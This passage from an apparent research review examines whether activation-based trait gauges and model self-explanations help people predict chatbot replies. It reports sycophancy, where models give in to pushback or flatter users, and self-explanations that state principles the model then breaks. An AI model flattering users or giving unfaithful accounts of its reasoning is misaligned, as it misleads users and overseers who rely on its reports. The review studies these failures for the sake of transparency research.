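| Factual | Factual | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.70 | 0.87 |

In Gemma the two kinds of sycophancy were nearly interchangeable, but in Llama a probe for one did poorly on the other, and their trait vectors were almost at right angles. Karny and colleagues used the same Llama model for their 2026 display, which had a single score for sycophancy. Depending on the examples used to build it, that score could respond to one kind and largely miss the other. Baez and colleagues fixed this problem by training a combined probe on both kinds, which reached 0.92 on each. But they took their readings at the end of the reply, so even these figures measure how well a probe recognises sycophancy in a reply already written rather than how well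 it predicts it.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction for giving in to pushback in the two models it tested. Even where vectors do work, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that they summarise what a model represents and do not fully explain the mechanism.

### What the MIT studies validated

In both studies, a Claude model wrote system prompts that requested traits at particular levels, such as empathy at 3 out of 10. Karny and colleagues tested how closely their scores followed those levels. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a straight-line fit to the requested levels explains, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

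| | *Neural Transparency* | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Traits | 8 | 6 |
| Requested levels | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| System prompts per trait | 25 | 100 |
| R² | 0.34 to 0.90 | At least 0.90 for every trait |

In the first study, R² was 0.73 or higher for five traits, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The researchers suggest that their examples represented hallucination poorly because it is hard to produce on demand. The second study had a much higher R² for sycophancy. Its lowest R² was also higher, partly because it left out hallucination. In both studies, the researchers picked the layer that gave the best R² on these same prompts, which slightly inflates the figures.

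The larger problem is that the requested level describes the instruction rather than the reply. Suppose a model's replies get warmer as the requested empathy rises from 1 to 5, then stay equally warm up to 10. A score that tracked only the request would keep rising and get a perfect R², but it would wrongly predict warmer replies at level 10 than at level 5. R² also can't detect a misplaced zero, because adding 0.3 to every score doesn't change R².

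In 2026, Karny and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate 60 of the system prompts. Their ratings were within about one point of the requested level on average, which supports the claim that Claude wrote suitable prompts. The judges didn't rate Llama's replies, so their ratings can't show whether a high empathy score came before a reply that people found empathetic.

Another of the researchers' checks also lacked ratings of the replies. They wrote messages meant to elicit each trait and measured how far its score moved on the rescaled range, where 1 is the maximum. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the empathy messages raised the empathy score by 0.66, but the sycophancy messages raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Llama's replies may not have been sycophantic, or they may have been sycophantic without the score reflecting it. Ratings would have helped to separate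 these explanations.

One participant, P224, asked a role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. P224 found the replies "very kind and empathetic" and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, but the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38.

Karny and colleagues count this as an error by P224 because they think activations can reveal a disposition that doesn't show in the text. That is possible, and another participant, who found a chatbot "robotic and uncaring", agreed with its negative score. But if the aim is to predict how the next reply will read, P224 may have been right and the gauge wrong. The scores can't settle this, since their accuracy is in question. The researchers would need to have people who hadn't seen the gauge rate the replies, ideally several per message, and then check whether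 the score predicted those ratings better than the conversation did.

### Users of closed models can't take these readings

All of these methods require access to the model's activations while it runs. Karny and colleagues used Llama because anyone can download and run it on their own computer. Lu and colleagues also used open models, and Anthropic links to a public demonstration where people can watch the Assistant Axis reading as they chat. People who use Claude or ChatGPT through the companies' apps see only the text and whatever else the company chooses to show.

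A company could take the readings and display them, but users could not check them. Karny and colleagues warn that a provider could make its chatbot look safer by showing less sycophancy than it had measured. Users also could not solve this by measuring a similar open model, because trait vectors are specific to the model they come from. Llama and Gemma, for example, differ even in whether sycophancy is one trait or two.

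## Do users predict a chatbot better when they see those readings?

Researchers at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab have tested such displays on people in three studies, all with open models from Meta, but none of the studies scored people's forecasts against the replies that followed. In the largest, people who saw the readings rated the chatbot more accurately than people who didn't, with accuracy measured by agreement with the readings themselves. Even a reading that forecasts a chatbot's next reply doesn't help someone who ignores it, misunderstands it or had already guessed as much from the conversation.

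### What the chatbot assumes about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each. The estimates come from linear probes and change as the conversation goes on. Users can override an estimate, for example by setting the gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

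These assumptions can affect the answers substantially. When the researchers altered the model's activations so that it treated the user as poor, it said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before. They also altered the activations along the directions that the panel reads, then asked GPT-4 which of two answers suited which kind of user. GPT-4 was right on 80 to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute. The panel therefore reads something that can change the replies, although the researchers made larger changes than a normal conversation might.

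Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried TalkTuner. They asked it for advice on a party outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window for one task, the panel for another, and the panel with its controls for the third. The experimenters compared the panel's estimates with what participants said about themselves. They also interviewed the participants and gave them questionnaires.

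Participants weren't asked to predict a reply. The closest measure was a questionnaire item on whether the responses "changed as I expected" after they used the controls. People can easily agree with that afterwards without having expected anything specific. Participants also completed the questionnaires only after using the ordinary window and the version with controls, so their answers can't isolate the effect of seeing the panel.

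After six turns, the panel showed participants' age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time. But even a wrong reading can help users predict the chatbot. One man, P4, had not mentioned his gender, and the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses, which anyone who had read "female" on the panel could have predicted. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases, where a wrong reading matched the chatbot's behaviour.

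Users can also know what the chatbot assumes about them and still not foresee how it will respond. Participant P4 asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then moved the chatbot's assumption about his socioeconomic status towards "low". The chatbot cut the trip to eight days, a kind of bias that neither he nor the researchers had expected.

TalkTuner's controls could be used for a counterfactual simulation test. Before changing a setting, users would write down how they expected the answer to change, and researchers would compare each prediction with the new answer. If only half of the users had used the panel before, comparing the two groups' accuracy would show whether experience with it improves predictions.

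### When is a user's prediction wrong?

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot that would support someone through difficult times. Each participant wrote a system prompt, then rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they expected the prompt to bring out each of eight traits. After that, 42 of them saw the sunburst chart of trait scores, while the other 38 saw only a list of definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

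The researchers split each trait into two opposites, such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic", and compared participants' predictions with the scores for 15 of the 16 labels, leaving out "toxic" because no chatbot registered on it. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15. On average, they expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious.

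However, participants' predictions correlated with the scores on all 15 labels. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected a warmer chatbot tended to have written a prompt with a higher empathy score. Their mistakes were mostly about how high or low the scores were overall, which depends on how the researchers built the scale.

Suppose a participant expects her chatbot to be warm and rates its empathy 9 out of 10. That rating is four fifths of the way from the midpoint to the top, so it converts to 0.8 on the chart's scale. The chart shows 0.5, because a full wedge stands for the most extreme prompts that a Claude model wrote for the researchers. She counts as having overestimated by 0.3, even if she has a good idea of how the chatbot will talk. If Claude had written milder prompts, the same activations might have scored 0.8, and her prediction would have been exactly right.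 Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting such coarse ratings may have made participants' predictions look more extreme than they were.

The correlation is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on where the researchers set the top of the scale. It suggests that people can infer quite a lot about the scores from a system prompt they wrote themselves.

The chart appeared only after these predictions, so the study did not test whether it made them more accurate. People who saw the chart wrote about as many prompts as the control group (an average of 1.64 compared with 1.58), and their chatbots scored about the same. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

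Users who saw the chart did report somewhat more trust in their chatbot at the end, though this result is shaky. The group averages differed by 0.46 standard deviations (d = 0.46), so the average person who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than about two thirds of the control group did.

One participant described the chart working as a warning. They had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, but the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and the chatbot then "presented false information". A good display should give this kind of warning, but this is one person's recollection, and a small model can give false information whatever the chart shows. Karny and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to show a benefit, since most reasonable prompts for a supportive chatbot produce an acceptable one.

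### A larger experiment with a live display

In *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) gave 246 people a harder task. Participants read a system prompt that the researchers had prepared instead of writing their own. The prompt was for either a formal, obedient assistant or a bold role-player willing to take on any character. Participants then rated the chatbot on six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated the same traits again.

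Everyone did this once without a display. In a second session, with the other system prompt, the researchers divided them into three groups:

- The 81 people in the control group again saw only a list of trait definitions.
- The 85 people with the static display saw a sunburst based on the system prompt, which didn't change during the chat.
- The 80 people with the live display saw a sunburst that updated after every turn, and a panel that plotted the history of any trait they selected. After each turn, a notice named the trait that had changed most since the turn before, and the message that had triggered the change pulsed.

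The researchers scored each set of ratings by its calibration error, the root-mean-square gap between a person's ratings and the model's trait scores. Squaring the gaps gives extra weight to large misses. If someone rates a chatbot's empathy at 1 when its score is −0.4, and matches the other five trait scores exactly, the error is still 0.57.

That is close to participants' average error without a display. Before chatting in the first session, their error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player. Chatting raised these errors to 0.63 and 0.71, measured against the same initial scores.

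In the second session, people with either display had lower errors than the control group. The table gives the differences as effect sizes, where a minus sign means a lower error:

| Ratings | Trait scores used for comparison | Either display against none | Live display against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | At the start | −0.49 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | At the start | −0.34 | No significant difference |
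| After the chat | At the end | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average over the chat | −0.36 | −0.32 |

These effects are modest. An effect size of −0.36 means the average person with a display had a lower error than about 64% of the control group. The live and static displays were identical until the chat began, so they couldn't have differed in the first row.

The live display's advantage over the static one is less certain. It appeared in only one of the three comparisons made after the chat (p = 0.037), and the researchers had not preregistered their predictions. They have a reasonable argument for focusing on that comparison, because participants had to rate the whole conversation. The displays' benefit was also concentrated in the role-player condition, where a static display was more likely to go out of date.

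Only the control group became significantly more confident in its ability to predict the chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays limited overconfidence. This is plausible, but the control group's increase only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and a significant increase in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the increases directly.

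### Scoring people against the gauge they saw

A lower error doesn't show that people learned anything about the chatbot's behaviour, because they may have learned only to predict the displayed scores. If the researchers had replaced the trait scores with random numbers, shown these to two of the groups, and measured everyone's predictions against them, the groups with the display would have done better because only they could see the numbers.

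The objection is strongest for the largest effect, which was in the ratings made before the chat. In the second session, participants with a display could see the sunburst while making these ratings, and the researchers scored the ratings against the values it showed. Anyone who copied those values accurately would have had an error close to zero.

The effect was surprisingly small. Many participants must have given ratings that differed from the chart, perhaps because they preferred their own reading of the prompt or had trouble turning the length of a wedge into a number. This result is better evidence about how people use a chart than about how well they can predict a chatbot.

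The wording of the second form may also have favoured people with a display. After observing the conversation, participants had to "rate the activation level" of each trait. The display used the same term, and hovering over a wedge showed its activation percentage. People with a display could take the question literally, while the control group had to guess from the chatbot's replies what activation meant.

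Karny and colleagues also checked whether participants got the direction of each trait right, such as whether the chatbot was toxic or respectful. The displays made the size of people's ratings more accurate but made no significant difference to whether the direction was right. This would happen if the displays mainly taught people to give less extreme ratings.

For example, suppose all six trait scores are 0.3 in one direction or the other. A participant rates every trait at 0.8 and gets the direction right for three of them. She misses by 0.5 on those three and by 1.1 on the others, so her root-mean-square error is 0.85. After seeing a chart with short wedges, she keeps the same directions but halves her ratings to 0.4. Her misses fall to 0.1 and 0.7, and her error falls to 0.50. She looks much better calibrated, but she still has the direction wrong for half the traits.

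The direction of a reading is probably more useful to a user than its exact size. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's praise needs to know whether the chatbot tends to flatter or to be honest, and gains little from learning that its sycophancy score is 0.3 rather than 0.6.

The first session's results also raise doubts about the gauge. After ten minutes of conversation with no display, the 246 participants agreed with the gauge about direction only 52% of the time, barely above chance. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people are bad at judging chatbots. But most people can tell whether a chatbot is being respectful or toxic to them, so the disagreement may instead mean that the gauge is a poor guide to how the replies come across.

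Several things could explain the disagreement without making the gauge useless. Its zero may be in the wrong place, so that mildly empathetic replies get a negative score. Some traits may have scored near zero, where direction hardly matters. Each person also rated a different conversation, so there were no second ratings to show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness. But the same doubts apply when the researchers use the gauge to score people's answers.

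The rise in error after the chat has the same two possible explanations. People may have formed a less accurate idea of the chatbot because they found it charming or forgot the system prompt. Or they may have learned how it really talked, which moved their ratings away from the scores.

### Does rating a whole conversation get round the problem?

Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't have read the answer off the display, because after the chat they had to judge the chatbot's behaviour across the whole conversation, which meant combining many readings. Rating a single turn, they say, would have been "a simple readout".

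This doesn't explain the ratings made before the chat, when there was only one reading to consider, but it is somewhat plausible for those made afterwards. No wedge showed the average over the conversation, so participants with the live display had to remember or reconstruct it, and those with the static display never saw the later scores.

But summarising the gauge's readings is different from summarising the chatbot's behaviour. The live display plotted each trait's history as a line of dots, so a user could estimate an average without reading any replies. The rating form appeared in the chat area, and people with the live display reported referring to the display more when they rated the chatbot than people with the static one did. The control group could use only the replies. So the comparison was still between people who had seen the quantity they were estimating and people who hadn't.

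Participants rated what the chatbot had already done, and the session then ended, so even a perfect summary of the conversation would not have been a forecast. Someone who correctly remembers that a chatbot was cold for nine turns may expect it to be cold on the tenth, but the experiment did not measure such expectations.

One participant, P229, may have learned something that would help predict the chatbot's behaviour. P229 asked it nine questions, on subjects from national politics to retirement savings, and watched "which questions made them swing the most". Before the chat, P229 expected the chatbot to be empathetic and rated its empathy at 0.4. Its empathy score averaged −0.46, and P229's final rating was −0.4.

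If P229 had worked out that questions about money made the chatbot colder, they would have learned something about its behaviour and could have predicted its tone the next time they asked one. But many people would expect a dry answer to a question about pensions even without a gauge. P229's close agreement with the scores is also weak evidence that the scores were right, because P229 had been watching them.

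The session of P146, who had the static display, is better evidence for the gauge. The sunburst showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic (0.08) throughout. When P146 asked whether it was a good idea to put the maximum into a retirement account, the hidden empathy score dropped to −0.65, and it averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P146 couldn't see these scores, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7.

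So P146's conclusion, based on the replies alone, matched the gauge reading, even though the static reading on display was misleading by then. This supports the claim that the score reflects something readers can notice, and shows that P146 didn't need the live reading. Karny and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate high and low errors, so the cases don't show how often either occurs.

### A kind-sounding chatbot with a cold score

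P224, the participant who rated a kind-sounding role-player as fully empathetic, had the live display but decided not to follow it. P224 wrote that reading the replies was enough to tell whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. At the sixth turn, the empathy score fell to −0.64 and the display flagged the change. P224's overall error was in roughly the highest 12%.

Karny and colleagues count P224's rating as the error. But the score was negative on every turn. If P224 described the replies fairly, anyone who used the scores to predict a cold reply would have been wrong repeatedly, when expecting continued kindness would have been right.

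The negative score might still have been a useful warning that the chatbot would soon become colder, or that it would respond badly if P224 revealed something painful. Researchers could test this by continuing the conversation from the sixth turn many times with different messages. They could then check whether the replies turned cold more often than in conversations that read just as kindly but had positive scores. If so, the warning was useful, and otherwise P224 was right to ignore it.

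The score might also measure some internal condition that never affects the replies, in which case it wouldn't help users predict the chatbot's behaviour.

TalkTuner's panel showed P4, a man, as a woman. The reading was wrong about him, but it matched the dresses the chatbot suggested, so it was a good guide to the chatbot's behaviour. P224's gauge, by contrast, may have measured the activations correctly but been a poor guide to the replies.

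### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would have people forecast replies they haven't seen, then score the forecasts against the judgement of readers who haven't seen the gauge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* provides a precedent for the first part, a human study in which 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions and the researchers compared the predictions with its actual answers. That study tested written explanations, but the same scoring would work for a gauge.

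Sycophancy would be a good trait to start with because users have a practical reason to want a warning about it. The researchers could collect 40 conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer, and stop each one just before the chatbot responds. They would record the trait scores at that point, then generate 20 replies to each conversation.

Three readers would judge each reply without seeing the scores or the system prompt. They would answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the chatbot give up its correct answer?", which is easier to agree on than a rating of sycophancy from −10 to +10. If the majority said yes for 14 of a conversation's 20 replies, the chatbot's chance of giving in would be about 70%.

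Other participants would then read the conversations up to the same point and estimate that chance. The researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups:

- One group would see only the conversation.
- One would see the conversation with its real trait scores.
- One would see the conversation with trait scores from a different conversation.

The third group sees false scores because any chart labelled "sycophantic" may remind people to look for flattery. If false scores helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from the reminder, and a sentence of advice could replace the chart. The researchers would tell participants only afterwards which kind of scores they had seen.

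Everyone would need practice first, because a new user can't know whether a sycophancy score of 0.4 means the chatbot gives in 20% of the time or 80%. Participants could work through 20 other conversations and see after each one how often the chatbot had given in. The group without scores would get the same practice, so any advantage for the other group would come from the scores, not the feedback.

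The researchers would compare the groups' average Brier scores. If these vary between participants with a standard deviation of 0.08, the researchers would need about 110 people per group, or 330 in all, to detect an improvement of 0.03 with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That is slightly larger than the 2026 experiment, but participants wouldn't have to spend 20 minutes chatting.

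If the real scores didn't help, the researchers could find out why by fitting a simple formula that combines the control group's average forecast for each conversation with its trait score, then testing it on new conversations. If the formula predicted better than the forecasts alone, the scores contained information that people had failed to use, and a clearer display might help. Otherwise, the scores added little to what readers could already tell, at least through a simple formula.

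This second analysis doesn't need a display, so doing it first would make sense. Karny and colleagues recorded trait scores after every message and have published their code and data. If the data include the conversations, other researchers could have people rate the existing replies and check whether the scores predicted the ratings. They could start with P224's conversation.

The result would depend on which conversations the researchers chose. In ordinary ones, the text and the gauge may so often lead to the same prediction that even a good gauge appears to add almost nothing. The researchers could therefore include a second set in which the gauge and a careful reading of the text lead to different predictions, and report the results separately. They would also have to report how common such conversations are, because a display that helps in one conversation out of a thousand may not be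 worth a permanent place on the screen.

Finally, the researchers could take the scores away and ask for ten more forecasts. If people who had used the real scores still did better than the control group, they would have learned something about the chatbot that they could apply without help, whereas losing their advantage would mean they had learned only how to use the scores. Karny and colleagues warn that people may come to depend on such displays and lose some of their own sense of how a chatbot behaves. If their accuracy fell below the control group's, that would be a sign of such a loss.

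## Does reading a system's reasoning or explanations help people predict it?

Researchers have tested chatbots' explanations of their reasoning more directly than they have tested trait scores. In several experiments, participants predicted a system's answers, and the researchers compared those predictions with the actual answers. The explanations have usually improved people's predictions only a little, although the same kind of explanation has improved other language models' predictions considerably.

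### Explanations of simpler programs

In 2018 Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a program that answered questions about pictures. They highlighted the parts of each picture that had mattered most to the answer. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the highlights did not help participants predict the program's answers. Hase and Bansal point out that participants saw explanations for the same items they had to predict, so an explanation could give away the answer. But that flaw should have made the highlights look more helpful than they were, so it can't explain why they didn't help.

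In Hase and Bansal's own forward test, participants studied 16 examples of a program's output, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again, without explanations for those. The researchers chose cases so that the program was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, participants could have scored well just by judging for themselves whether a film review was positive.

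Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME, which lists the most influential words or facts with a weight for each, produced the 11-point gain on the income task but only a one-point gain on film reviews. Another method, which showed participants a similar example, added almost ten points when they predicted the result for an altered case. It didn't help in the forward test, perhaps because participants had to remember what they had learnt from the explanations, which some said was difficult.

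One film review shows how an explanation can help. The program had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that counted towards a positive rating, so participants could infer that the result would stay positive. Five of six responses were correct with LIME or the similar example, compared with three of six before.

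Participants' ratings of the explanations were not clearly linked to whether they predicted correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction.

Arora and colleagues gave explanations a better chance of helping by letting people experiment with the program. Their 173 participants read hotel reviews and guessed whether the program had classified each one as genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the program less confident in its classification, and watched the confidence change as they typed. In the training rounds, some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classification.

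One of the programs gave every word a fixed weight and added up the weights, so the weights explained its verdicts completely and accurately. Participants who saw these weights as highlights guessed 54.5% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no highlights. With about 25 people in each group, the true effect could range from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of seven. Participants also guessed the verdicts of a neural network built on the language model BERT, and no explanation clearly improved those guesses either.

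A complete explanation can fail like this because applying it takes too much arithmetic. A participant may learn that "my" and "family" push a review towards "fake", but to predict the verdict on a new 100-word review, she would have to remember the weights of most of its words and add them up in her head. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property prices in which people could predict the output of a simple formula with two inputs, but not of one with eight.

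Changing a verdict takes less knowledge than predicting one. During training, Arora and colleagues gave some participants a list of 40 words typical of fake or genuine reviews, taken from a simple program that had been trained to imitate the neural network. Later, without the list, these participants reversed the network's verdict on 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had trained without explanations. They had learnt something about the network, but they guessed its verdicts no more accurately than the other group. A chatbot user who wants to reword a request to avoid a refusal may need only this kind of knowledge.

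### Casablanca and the bacon sandwich

A language model can write its own explanation in ordinary sentences, and those sentences may state a general rule. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tests whether readers can use such a rule to predict the model's answers to other questions. One example went like this:

1. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork.
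2. They chose a related question that the explanation seemed to settle: is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?
3. A reader who applied the explanation would predict another "yes".
4. GPT-4 answered "no".

The explanation was coherent and factually correct, and the reader drew the obvious conclusion from it, but wrongly predicted what GPT-4 would do. Across many questions, people's conclusions matched the model's answers about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations that people found more plausible were no better a guide to the model's other answers. The match rate can detect bad explanations, though. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen.

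The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped. It leaves out the questions the explanations didn't settle, a little under half of the factual ones, and the researchers didn't test readers who saw no explanation. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered "yes" about the BLT might well have guessed "yes" about the pork belly.

### More confident, but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth made this comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Their 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and the answer given by GPT-4, which was presented as a "robot". They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The instructions were to predict the robot's answer, not to give their own.

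Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

The gain in accuracy amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. For example, if participants changed 100 predictions, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, they would gain 14, and 100 coin flips give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time, because everyone made the predictions with explanations last. Still, confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale, which is a large rise for a second look to produce. The trait displays in Karny and colleagues' experiment did not raise confidence in this way.

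Greater confidence can make someone a worse forecaster even if her accuracy improves. A participant who was right 61.4% of the time and always claimed to be 75% sure would have a Brier score of 0.26. If, after reading explanations, she was right 63.4% of the time but claimed to be 90% sure, her score would worsen to 0.30. She would have scored 0.25 by always claiming to be 50% sure. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't convert neatly into probabilities, so the forecasts of Hong and Roth's participants may not have worsened this much.

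The benefit also depended on how the researchers had made the follow-up question:

| Change to the question | Example of a follow-up | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (instead of a car)? | 76% | 80% |
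| Changed a quantity | Do *some* (instead of all) birds fly? | 82% | 84% |
| Contradicted an assumption | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Had a language model write a related question | Varied | 53% | 53% |

The last row averages questions written by three different models. Participants were close to chance on these, and explanations made no difference. They did worst on questions that contradicted an assumption, scoring below chance even when they could see the explanation.

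### When an explanation helps

Hong and Roth also asked participants to justify each guess. Some guessed correctly because the explanation stated a criterion that GPT-4 used again. In one case, the explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. The participant inferred that few students in the United States are guaranteed a lunch, and used this to predict the answer to the follow-up question.

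In other cases the explanation was accurate but unnecessary. When the follow-up was nearly identical to the original question, participants assumed that GPT-4 would answer both the same way, and they were usually right. For example, an explanation about the animals in Washington's zoo only confirmed what one participant had already guessed.

An explanation could also leave out the detail a participant needed to predict the system's next answer. GPT-4 had answered that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up question changed one of those conditions, and the participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would give the same answer.

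In the most worrying cases, participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. But the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up.

A reader can check whether an explanation states a rule and whether that rule covers the next question, but not whether the model will apply it again. In the Casablanca example, the explanation stated a rule that covered the next question, and the reader still predicted the model's answer incorrectly.

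### Bigger gains for machine readers

Hong and Roth gave a similar task to two language models, which they call judges. Explanations improved the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge improved less because it already predicted fairly well without them. Explanations helped about as much whether GPT-4 and the other models wrote them before or after answering.

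Explanations were especially useful to the judges when the model's original answer was wrong. Without an explanation, a judge often predicted that the model would repeat its answer. For wrong answers, GPT-4's explanations made this prediction 20 to 30 percentage points less common when the follow-up questions came from language models. A reader who sees the mistaken belief behind an answer may realise that the belief doesn't affect the next question.

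These gains are far larger than the two points people gained, but people had to guess every time, whereas a judge could decline to guess if it decided that the model's answer didn't follow from what it had read. Suppose a judge answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 35 right, but with explanations it answers 90 and gets 63 right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, its accuracy rises from 35% to 63%, although it is still right 70% of the time when it answers. Something like this probably happened, because the weaker judge started at 40.5% on questions with an added fact, below the 50% expected from coin flips.

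The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that people answered, the judge's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, also without human predictors, on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In a typical task, a model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision about a second patient, whose record differed from the first patient's in no more than two details. The records came from real datasets, which avoided the unnatural combinations of details that can arise when someone invents a changed case.

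If a predictor is already right 90% of the time, an explanation can add at most ten points. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% without the explanation to 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%.

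All 18 models wrote explanations that helped. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% for diagnosing diabetes. The people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5% by the same formula. This gap is a good reason not to assume that a machine's gain would carry over to people, but it doesn't show that people use explanations worse than machines do, because those people answered different questions about an older model.

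Even the best models sometimes wrote explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 6 to 9% of cases for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models that Mayne and colleagues list, and in 15% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

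A reader needs a clear general principle to predict the next case, so a principle that the model doesn't follow is especially misleading. A vaguer explanation would have left the predictors less sure, but it might have misled them less.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that models' explanations of themselves are faithful. A model has no separate access to information about the process that produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. A model that tends to agree with its users may also offer a coherent reason that has little to do with the real cause.

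Developers have had trouble measuring whether a system's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness.

Mayne and colleagues propose judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it improves predictions, but one of their experiments shows that an explanation can do this without reporting anything from inside the model. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The second model had no information about how the first had reached its decision. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

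The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit may come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer, which reminds the reader which details of the case are likely to matter.

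If so, people who know the subject may gain little, because they can supply such an account themselves. This fits the smaller gain for Hong and Roth's stronger judge and the earlier experiment in which models' explanations of their own unusual behaviour helped weak predictors and misled strong ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They are right when a single failure would do serious harm, since nothing in GPT-5.2's stated principle indicated that the model would depart from it in the mirror-image case. Explanations that help on average are good enough for someone who only wants to guess how a chatbot will answer a quiz question. However, they also cite research in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong, so readers are unlikely to recognise the failures by how convincing the explanation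 sounds.

Users can test some explanations instead of trusting them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit a text as little as possible to change how they classified it. For example, a model that had classified a film review as positive had to make it negative. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model to check whether its classification had changed.

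Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models of different sizes. The share of edits that changed the verdict rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear effect of size among closed models. When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the verdict. The explanations therefore looked more reasonable to people but were a worse guide to the models' behaviour.

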